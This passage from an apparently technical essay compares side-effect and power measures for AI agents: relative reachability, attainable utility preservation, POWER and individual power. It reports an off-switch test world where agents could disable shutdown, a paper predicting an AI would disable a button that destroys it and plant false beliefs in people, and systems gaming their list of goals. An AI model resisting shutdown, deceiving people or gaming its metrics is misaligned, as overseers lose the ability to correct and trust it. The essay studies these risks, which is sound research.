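The distance between two states is the same in both directions, so it can show that a million homes changed but not whether the change was welcome. Counting homes is also a favourable example, because other distances can track harm poorly. If impact were measured in metres, a robot would be penalised more for rolling a ball across a park than for opening a gas tap. A designer who has found a distance that reflects harm could use it directly in an impact penalty, since impact penalties have included a distance measure from the start.

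Weights can express both size and direction, and they can treat a home with a ventilator differently from a home with a lamp. But a designer who has the weights can also do without the bits. The worst expected harm the agent could choose to cause is

$$\max_a \sum_{s'} U(s')\,W(s'\mid a),$$

which is one home for the lamp, a million for the button and a million for the operator with separate switches. It falls to 500,000 for a button that works half the time. This gets the order right in every case, including the operator's, where weighted empowerment was out by a factor of a million.

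The best argument for leaving an information measure unweighted is that people seldom know what the weights should be. Counting options is a reasonable hedge when future goals are uncertain, and Catenacci Volpi and Polani's agent was doing this outside its tunnel. It works less well as a defence against harm, because the uncertainty then concerns outcomes that nobody has thought to weigh. Relative reachability can also weight states, but someone has to choose those weights. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability value of information is based on a system's own survival instead, but someone still has to decide which system's survival counts.

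A designer who weights outcomes by hand must again list vases, sockets and walls, and must also choose a default weight for everything not on the list. If the default is zero, the agent incurs no penalty for destroying anything the designer forgot. If the default is one for every object disturbed, the measure again counts disturbing dust as much as disturbing a home.

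## Measuring power by attainable value

Breaking a vase rules out every later task that needs it. A designer who can't list everything worth protecting could therefore ask an agent to preserve its own ability to do other things. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Oregon State University built several penalties on this idea. The penalties depend on which states or goals the agent can no longer reach, whereas empowerment depends only on how many states it can still reach.

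### States an agent can still reach

Relative reachability starts from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, the reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ of 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99, a state a hundred steps away scores 0.37, and an unreachable state scores zero. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance doesn't affect the score, which is then the best chance of ever reaching the state.

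*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* then compares where the agent is now, $s_t$, with a baseline $b_t$. In a world with $m$ possible states, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;R(b_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\big).$$

For each state $y$, the formula takes the reachability of $y$ from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. It counts gains as zero, so a newly reachable state can't make up for a lost one, and averages the losses over all states.

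Suppose an operator can permanently disconnect any of a million homes, and the model represents only which homes have power. Disconnecting one home makes every state in which that home has power unreachable. Those are half of all states, so without discounting the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for disconnecting two homes and just under 1 for disconnecting all million. Each additional home adds half as much as the one before, so the penalty for disconnecting every home is only about twice the penalty for disconnecting one.

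### Goals an agent can still pursue

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, gives the agent's new reward as

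$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the best the agent could do at each auxiliary goal. The denominator is the total the agent could attain if it did nothing at this step, so the fraction measures change relative to that total. $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable, which makes AUP a penalty on power as well as on impact. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one auxiliary goal for each state and only losses counted.

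### Which penalties worked in small worlds

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* also tested how much the choice of baseline matters. The three baselines were the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, and the state that would follow if the agent had skipped only its latest action, which is called stepwise inaction. The researchers combined each baseline with relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, a cruder method that measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state.

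The sushi belt tested for interference with other people's actions. In a second world, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent got a reward for taking it off. If the penalty compares the agent's world with one in which the vase broke, the agent has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The researchers call this offsetting. In the third world, the shortest route trapped a box in a corner.

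| Baseline | Measure | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never acted | Unreachability | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Never acted | Relative reachability | Yes | Only without discounting, and counting only losses | Yes |
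| Never acted | Attainable utility | Yes | Sometimes, at best | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unreachability fails with the box because the agent can't restore the exact baseline state after pushing in either direction: even if it pushes the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test for a similar reason: the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is constant and has no effect.

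The table shows each penalty at the strength that scored highest on a hidden measure of safety and success. A designer who could compute that score in the real world would have little need for the penalty.

Turner ran a similar comparison in five small worlds, one of which had an off-switch the agent could disable. Penalties that count only losses failed in that world, because an agent that stays on loses no options compared with one that gets switched off. AUP with absolute differences and the stepwise baseline passed in all five. Relative reachability as first published failed in two, but Turner expects it would pass with the same baseline and absolute differences. On this evidence, whether a penalty measured reachable states or attainable goals mattered less than which baseline it used and whether it counted gains.

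The agent also had to look more than one step ahead, because it had two steps in which to disable the switch, and doing nothing on the first still left it the second. For a single auxiliary goal of staying on, with Turner's discount factor of 0.996, the change in attainable value was 1 point in a comparison one step ahead and 250 points in a comparison with actual shutdown.

### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

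The stepwise baseline has its own problem, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task.

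That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it can also give an agent a reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline allows useful offsetting while preventing harmful offsetting. In a 2021 interview with Turner, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, gave a starker example, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have.

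A dangerous default also makes the penalty too lenient. If a car would crash as soon as its software stopped steering, nearly any damage looks acceptable by comparison.

### Larger tests

All of these worlds were tiny, and the agents were far simpler than the language-model agents that people now test on websites. Two follow-ups in 2020 used more difficult settings.

Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent for its ability to complete an unknown later task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. In a deterministic world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They tested the method on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. With two boxes, an agent without the extra reward got both stuck. An agent whose extra reward was computed exactly got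 neither stuck, and one using a neural-network approximation got 0.53 stuck on average. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and the agent using the approximation got 1.04 stuck on average.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The designers counted disturbance to green cells as a side effect but did not tell the agent. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a network that compressed the agent's view of the game to one number. This cut side effects in all four tasks, to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the level for the same training method without a penalty. In the 39% task, where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent also earned 11% more reward than the agent without a penalty.

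A cruder penalty, on any cell that differed from its starting value, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But it earned less reward in those tasks, and usually none in the task with random cells. These results are good evidence that AUP can work outside the smallest grids, but weaker evidence about significance, because the test counted every green pattern equally.

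### Two-thirds for a city, two-thirds for a lamp

Turner's other measure, POWER, scores a position instead of an action. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines it as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

For a reward function $R$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$ of possible goals, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ when it discounts later rewards by $\gamma$ per step. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Power is the mean of this result over all the goals in the distribution.

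Suppose the agent stands at the button that cuts power to a million homes, and either outcome will last forever. Give "city lit" and "city dark" independent rewards, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent takes whichever is higher. The chance that both fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so the expected value of the higher one is

$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The button has a POWER of 2/3, and so does a lamp switch, with "lamp on" and "lamp off" in place of the two cities. An agent with no choice gets 1/2, the average of a single draw.

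When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER is invariant to relabelling for the same reason empowerment is. Renaming the states only changes which draw belongs to which name, and swapping the draws leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses this property in one of its proofs.

POWER does improve on capacity in one respect, because it measures how far the agent can shift the odds. If an agent has one chance to act and its choice shifts the probability of a blackout by $\delta$, its POWER is $1/2 + \delta/6$. A button that works half the time therefore raises POWER above $1/2$ by half as much as a reliable one. POWER also correctly orders the two unreliable buttons that capacity ranked the wrong way round. The button on the reliable grid, which causes a blackout one time in a hundred, scores 0.502, while the one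 on the decrepit grid, which raises the risk by eight percentage points, scores 0.513.

More options add little to POWER, though. With $n$ final outcomes, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, so an operator with a separate switch for every home scores almost exactly 1, only about 1.5 times the score of an operator with the button.

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best way to reach each goal. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers would win. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* therefore offers a version based on the policies an agent knows. In its example, there are five final outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, the score is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 once it can find three outcomes and 5/6 once it can find all five. If the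 button were locked behind a password, the agent's score would likewise depend on whether it knew the password.

### Where significance gets in

Changing the distribution of goals can make the choice in the city worth more than the choice in the lamp room. If rewards for the city range from 0 to 1,000,000 and rewards for the lamp from 0 to 1, having the choice is worth 166,667 points in the city and 0.17 in the lamp room. But this difference comes from the ranges somebody chose, and half of the goals in the distribution still reward a dark city more than a lit one.

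The result also depends on how the rewards for different homes are related. If each home gets an independent pair of rewards between 0 and 1, one for being lit and one for being dark, the homes with a higher reward for dark largely cancel out those with a higher reward for lit. The choice is then worth only about 163 points, although the same million homes lose power.

A lamp and a blackout can also differ in the options they leave an agent later. The agent can keep flipping the lamp, so its POWER stays at 2/3. After a permanent blackout, its POWER falls to 1/2, and AUP penalizes pressing the button for that loss. The next table gives the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$, for an agent that values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. It assumes that neither button press can be undone.

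| Measure | Lamp | Button that cuts power | Button that restores power |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER before the agent acts, random goals | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| AUP cost of acting, many random goals | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AUP cost of acting, one goal: homes with power | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With random goals, an agent can attain 2/3 on average if it waits and 1/2 if it presses, so pressing reduces what it can attain by a quarter. With Turner's default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the penalty for the blackout is 0.17 points, so an agent that got one point for causing it would still cause it. The penalty is the same for ending a storm blackout and for smashing the lamp. Only the last row gives the right results for all three devices, because its auxiliary goal is about homes with power.

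AUP also does little to keep the robot out of the control room. A robot at the open door could already walk in and press the button a few steps later, so walking in barely changes what it can attain. The penalty would matter more if the robot took a key it would otherwise lose the chance to get.

### Can a penalty do without human values?

Turner justifies using random goals by arguing that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor, and damaging a machine interferes with every objective that needs the machine. These include the correct objective, even if nobody has written it down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue ours. The experiments offer limited support for this. In the small worlds, five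 random goals were enough, and none had to resemble the true objective.

A penalty of exactly zero would fully justify the argument, because an action that changes attainable value for none of the goals in a sufficiently broad distribution changes it for no goal at all, including ours. A small penalty guarantees much less. Someone who values a lit city at 1 and a dark one at 0 loses everything in the blackout, even though the average loss over random goals is 0.25.

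The formula also measures the robot's abilities rather than people's. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it. Turner replied that people's possible actions are hard to specify. If people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing, their losses are limited, provided that the robot's ability is a fair guide to theirs. Turner acknowledged that it sometimes isn't. A warehouse robot with its own generator and auxiliary goals that concern only the warehouse would lose nothing in a city-wide blackout, so the penalty for causing one would be zero.

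Critics doubt that a measure without values can trade off different harms correctly. In one of their examples, a machine has to drive over a person, some pigeons or some cats. If the model records only who is alive, relative reachability with equal weights assigns a penalty of 0.5 to killing the person, which rules out half of all states, and 0.75 to killing two pigeons. This wrongly makes driving over the person the better option. AUP with independent random rewards produces the same ranking.

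A defender could reply that in a realistic model, a person's death would close off more of the robot's options than the loss of two birds, because people repair machines, answer questions and open doors. That may well be true of most people, but their value would then depend on their usefulness to the robot, and a bedridden patient could count for less than a forklift.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests adding a weight for each state, which the agent could learn from human feedback. Weights can fix the example, but the weight needed roughly doubles with each extra pigeon, because each pigeon doubles the number of states. If states in which the person is alive weigh ten times as much as the others, the penalty for killing the person is 0.91, which is more than for killing two pigeons but less than for killing four. For killing the person to be penalized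 more than killing ten pigeons, the weight has to exceed 1,023, and for thirty pigeons it has to exceed a billion.

Weighting goals works better here than weighting states. With one auxiliary goal for each creature's survival, the losses add up, so a weight of 31 on the person is enough to outweigh thirty pigeons with a weight of 1 each. Krakovna and colleagues' proposal to learn the distribution of future tasks from human feedback would allow this weighting. But a designer who uses one goal per creature has already decided that creatures are what count, and feedback then has to determine how much each creature counts relative to the others.

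Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a chemical plant. If the penalty is on the mass of waste, the plant's software will produce a little toxic waste rather than a lot of harmless oxygen, and making the penalty stronger or weaker doesn't help. They accept that auxiliary goals can express the difference between toxic and harmless waste, but writing those goals brings back the original risk of leaving something out. They also note that penalties on change assume the world is already arranged largely as people want it. That assumption is also a judgement about value, and it is a poor one after a storm has cut the power.

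The designer's job may still be easier than writing down a complete objective. Turner suggests training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those skills as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The penalty would then cover breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment, without a separate rule for each accident. A designer worried about blackouts could add the goal of keeping homes supplied with electricity, without having to foresee the button.

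Random goals are more plausible as a way to limit power itself, because money, access and staying switched on help with so many goals that testing almost any sample would detect them. But by 2021, Turner was less hopeful about using such a limit on very capable systems. Even if a penalty had a reliable setting for how much impact to allow, competing developers would each have a reason to raise it a little further.

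## Measuring power by the goals people can attain

A penalty on what a robot can attain protects people only as far as the robot's abilities resemble theirs. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed measuring people's abilities directly. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the measure from axioms. The idea of measuring abilities comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who judges how well off people are by what they are really free to do and be. The measure, called individual power, rises with the number of goals a person could attain and how reliably they could attain them. An AI can calculate it without knowing which of those goals the person has.

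### From capabilities to bits

A goal, in this theory, is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the kitchen light is on. Person $h$'s capability for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C_h(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ and } s \text{ is not in } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_h(s',g)] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

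where $s'$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma_h$ lies between 0 and 1. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced a little for every step of delay. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. The expectation depends on what the person would do in pursuit of $g$, so the AI needs a model of human behaviour, which can include habits, mistakes and false beliefs about other people.

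Six axioms narrow down this formula without settling it. One of them, for example, makes capability zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. The paper then picks the simplest formula that satisfies all six. The axioms for individual power are more restrictive, and lead to

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

The measure is a sum because it must meet four requirements. Swapping the capabilities of two goals must leave individual power unchanged, which the paper calls neutrality. Raising any capability must raise individual power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them gives the person more power, and an unattainable goal must add nothing. Any measure that meets these requirements adds up some function of each capability and then rescales the total, by a standard theorem from welfare economics.

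The exponent $\zeta$ reflects a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. With an exponent of 1, both people would have one bit, because $2 \times 1$ and $4 \times \tfrac12$ both equal 2. With an exponent of 2, the person with the coin tosses has $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14) = 0$ bits, while the other still has one. A further axiom requires that delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power. This rules out every function of the capability except raising it to a fixed exponent.

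The logarithm makes power additive. Someone who can attain any of four goals at work (2 bits) and, independently, any of eight at home (3 bits) can attain any of 32 combinations, so their total power is $2 + 3 = 5$ bits.

*A Fair Objective* argues for an exponent of 2 on grounds of symmetry. A person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If the $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 gives $-\log_2 k$ bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. Empowerment is zero both in that case and when a single outcome is inevitable.

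The paper describes the information it uses as "rather structural than semantic." The AI has to know which states are possible, where actions lead and how people with a given goal behave, but not what attaining a goal would mean to anyone.

### How it compares with empowerment

Empowerment and individual power are directly comparable in a one-step choice. Suppose every outcome counts as a goal, the exponent is 1, and the person always takes the best action for their goal. Individual power is then at least as high as empowerment, and with $k$ outcomes neither can exceed $\log_2 k$ bits. For higher exponents, individual power is an upper bound on a version of empowerment that subtracts a charge for unpredictability:

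$$\max_{p(a)}\big[I(A;S') - (\zeta-1)\,H(S'\mid A)\big].$$

The table applies both measures to an agent whose possible goals are a lit city and a dark one, without discounting.

| The agent's position | Empowerment | Individual power, exponent 1 | Individual power, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button that always works | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A button that works half the time | 0.32 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.32 bits |
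| Reliable grid, a press causes a blackout 1% of the time | 0.0053 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| Decrepit grid, a press raises the risk from 46% to 54% | 0.0046 bits | 0.11 bits | −0.78 bits |

A lamp switch would score one bit in every column. With an exponent of 1, individual power ranks the two weak buttons correctly, which empowerment does not. With an exponent of 2, the order reverses because the agent can't rely on getting either outcome on the decrepit grid. This is reasonable for measuring how secure the agent's own position is, but not how much damage it could do, so the measure is better suited to the people an AI affects than to the AI itself.

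People also make mistakes. Suppose someone is 21 times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other one. With an exponent of 2, their individual power peaks at 2.46 bits, when they have 20 options. If an AI offered them 1,000 options, they would pick the one they want only 2% of the time, and their individual power would fall to −1.24 bits. Their empowerment would be 9.97 bits, because empowerment is calculated as if they could use every option perfectly.

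A person's mistakes also give the AI a reason to check its instructions. Suppose a person wants one of two things done and gives the wrong command 10% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the AI acts at once, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, but asking a second time lowers it to 0.958, because the added delay reduces capability more than the remaining errors do. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

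### From attainment to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 how the two measures are related over several steps. The link is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Let $G$ be the person's goal, equally likely to be any of $N$ candidates, and let $\xi$ be the trajectory that follows from state $s$. No trajectory satisfies two of the goals. Then

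$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s) \;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s) \;\le\; E(s).$$

On the right is empowerment, in the version that lets the person react to what they see and counts whole trajectories.

Next to it is directed information, the influence that the person's actual behaviour generates. It adds up, step by step, what the actions so far tell an observer about the next state beyond what the earlier states already show:

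$$I(A\to\xi\mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) credits the present definition of the measure to James Massey in 1990 and traces its origins to work by Marko in the 1960s. Directed information is mainly used to find the capacity of channels with feedback. Ordinary mutual information would be misleading as a measure of influence, because someone who watches the weather and writes it down produces notes that correlate perfectly with the weather without affecting it. The directed information from the notes to the weather is zero. Directed information can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways a person could act, including the way they actually do.

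Goal revelation, $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, is the number of bits an observer learns about the goal from the trajectory. It can't exceed the directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

The floor, $B(s)$, comes from individual power. If people usually get what they want, an observer can guess what they wanted by looking at what they got. Such an observer guesses wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon = 1 - 2^{I_h(s)}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain a good guesser can be, then gives

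$$B(s) = \log_2 N - H(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(N-1),$$

where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. The floor is zero if $\varepsilon$ is as high as the error rate of random guessing. With two goals, each attainable 90% of the time, and an exponent of 1, it is 0.531 bits.

High individual power therefore guarantees a good deal of goal revelation, which guarantees at least as much empowerment. Neither guarantee holds in reverse, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample for each.

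### The toggle board and the scrambled interface

Imagine a person in a hall with four rooms leading off it. Their goal is to be in one particular room, and they have three moves. An assistant that doesn't know the goal can either open the doors or keep them shut and switch on a board of seven toggles that affect nothing except their own positions.

| What the assistant switches on | Possible trajectories | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
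|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toggle board | $8^3 = 512$ | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| The doors | $4\times3+1 = 13$ | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

With the board on, at each move the person can flip one of seven toggles or wait. With the doors open, they can enter any of four rooms on any of three moves, or enter none. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would shut the doors. A bigger board would strengthen that preference, since 1,000 toggles would give almost 30 bits of empowerment.

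A person could give up on reaching a room and use the toggles to signal which one they wanted. That would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, but they would still be stuck in the hall.

The example depends on the list of goals. If the toggles were the keys of a piano and the person wanted to play, the board would be the useful choice. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have good reason to think the pattern is common, because people have few goals compared with the number of ways the world can be, and those goals are coarse. For example, we want a room to be clean but don't care where each speck of dust lies.

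The scrambled interface has two goals. In its working form, people who pursue either goal attain it 90% of the time and otherwise end up in the same failure state. An observer therefore learns the goal 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing one goal produces the other, revelation stays at 0.9 bits because each outcome other than failure still identifies the goal pursued. But attainment falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

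Empowerment is invariant to a swap of outcomes, and goal revelation is invariant to this swap for the same reason. No measure with this invariance can therefore guarantee that people get what they want. Individual power does change under the swap, because capability compares the goal a person pursues with the outcome they get.

This result assumes that people keep using the interface as before. The users with the reversed mouse adapted to it, and someone who noticed that two buttons had swapped places would press the other one. Individual power can account for such adaptation only if the AI's model of the person predicts it. If the model overestimated how quickly people adapt, a scrambled interface would get a good score.

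### How often the measures agree

Both counterexamples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in random one-step environments. They generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal.

The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Identifying one goal out of five takes 2.32 bits, so most of the information about the goal was lost. Nearly all of that loss came from unpredictable outcomes, and 0.138 bits were lost because two goals sometimes had the same best action.

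| | Empowerment and revelation | Revelation and floor | Empowerment and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Same best state out of 50 | 57.8% | 41.8% | Not reported |

The floor rises whenever individual power does, so the two rank these states identically. The researchers compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, but random choice would produce agreement only 2% of the time. The misses were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of the others in its environment on goal revelation.

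The environments also favoured agreement because every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless toggles, and nobody had scrambled the outcomes. Correlations were lower with more actions and outcomes. With twelve actions and eight goals, for example, the correlation between revelation and the floor was 0.56. An assistant that searches for the highest score is also more likely than a random draw to find something like the toggle board.

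### A floor that logs can supply

Individual power depends on how people would fare with goals they may never have, which nobody can read off a log. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor under goal revelation, from two quantities that a company could estimate. One is $\bar P$, the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is $q$, the share of all candidate goals that an average session satisfies, whether or not anybody intended it. Goal revelation is at least

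$$\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}.$$

If there are ten goals, an average session satisfies two of them, and people get what they want 80% of the time, the lower bound is 1.2 bits. This version also works when goals overlap. But someone has to label what each user was trying to do, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on those labels.

The formula also gives a positive value when people do worse than chance. When there are two goals and each session satisfies exactly one of them, success rates of 90% and 10% both give 0.531 bits. A company would therefore have to check the success rate as well as the bits, or it could miss a scrambled interface. The researchers recommend using the floor to monitor a system but not to train it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement gives it an incentive to corrupt that measurement.

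### A million households

To apply individual power to a blackout, we need a way to combine the scores of many people. *A Fair Objective* derives one from a further set of axioms:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The exponent $\xi$ sets how much extra weight goes to people with little power. The axioms allow any positive value. Heitzig and Potham had earlier asked for a value of at least 1, and chose 1 because no gain to one other person who already has a binary choice can then make up for taking away someone's last binary choice.

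This changes the assessment of an assistant that disconnects the one light switch in each of nine households to give its user, who had nothing to control, a dimmer with 1,024 settings. The plain sum of everyone's bits rises, but aggregate power falls by 0.71 bits, so an assistant maximising aggregate power would leave the switches alone. The same property should discourage, but wouldn't rule out, the harm to bystanders that Yang and colleagues found in their simulated rooms.

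Now suppose that $N$ households each have four goals they can attain for certain, and that two of the four need electricity. A household has 2 bits of individual power before a blackout and 1 bit after it. With $\xi = 1$, each household contributes $\tfrac14$ to the sum before the blackout and $\tfrac12$ after it. If $k$ households lose power, the sum rises from $N/4$ to $(N+k)/4$, so aggregate power falls by

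$$\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{k}{N}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The table assumes that the population consists of a million households.

| What the agent can do | Agent's empowerment | Effect on aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off one household | 1 bit | −0.0000014 bits |
| Cut power to a million homes | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Restore power to a million homes | 1 bit | +1 bit |

Under this measure, cutting off the whole city counts about 693,000 times as much as cutting off one household, and restoring power counts as an improvement, without anyone having to specify that blackouts are bad. The measure gives the right results because it counts the households' options instead of the agent's. Measuring the households' empowerment would work nearly as well in this example.

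The size of the loss also depends on who else is in the population. If the same million households were part of a country of ten million, aggregate power would fall by only 0.14 bits.

### Goals that all weigh the same

Like empowerment, individual power doesn't distinguish a household that loses a ventilator from one that loses a television, if both go from four attainable goals to two. The AI might predict that the person on the ventilator will die, which would rule out their later goals too. Suppose that person lives alone and goes from four attainable goals to one. Losing the ventilator then lowers aggregate power three times as much as losing the television. That is better than treating the two losses equally, but few people would say that a death is only three times as bad as an evening without television. A higher $\xi$ would increase this factor, to five at $\xi = 2$.

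Economists had already met this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one way to rank sets of options, by counting the options in each. They called the principle naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result to the axiom that any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, whatever the options are. Weakening the other two axioms adds only rankings that count options up to some maximum. Neutrality has a similar effect on individual power, which is the logarithm of a count when every goal is either certain or impossible.

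Foster discusses two alternatives to counting options. One is to give each option a weight. The other, due to Kenneth Arrow, averages the value of the best available option over the preferences a person might turn out to have. But if every preference is possible and equally likely, this average can reduce to counting options again. Turner's POWER also reduces to counting when goals are random, since its value for $n$ final outcomes depends only on $n$.

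*A Fair Objective* suggests a related change, in which an AI would learn which goals people are likely to have and weight them accordingly. That would help with the dust and the toggles, but how likely someone is to have a goal is different from how much it matters to them. People rarely intend to use a fire escape, so a measure weighted by likely goals would put little value on keeping it clear.

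### Who chooses the goals

Even without weights, the list of goals can also distort the result. *A Fair Objective* warns about this, because some goals come in many more variations than others. Take the households with four goals, and suppose the AI's model splits one goal that doesn't need electricity, such as sitting in the garden, into a thousand versions that differ in where the chair stands. Each household now has 1,003 attainable goals before the blackout and 1,001 after it. The same blackout of all million homes then lowers aggregate power by 0.003 bits instead of 1.

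A developer could do this by accident, and an AI with any say over the list would have a reason to do it on purpose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that a system maximising individual power can game its choice of goals. One alternative is to drop the separate list and treat every state in the model as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the model's world into states. Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals in their earlier paper, partly because the measure would behave badly when someone refined the model.

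The experimental evidence is still limited. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to increase the power of one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. That is encouraging, but the world was a small grid with one person in it, and every open cell was a possible goal.

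*A Fair Objective* also predicts some less welcome behaviour. An AI that people rely on would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that enabled them to attain more of their goals. The paper recommends that an AI favour actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. It suggests that such an AI might be safer than one that maximises an ordinary reward, and calls for independent attempts to break the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

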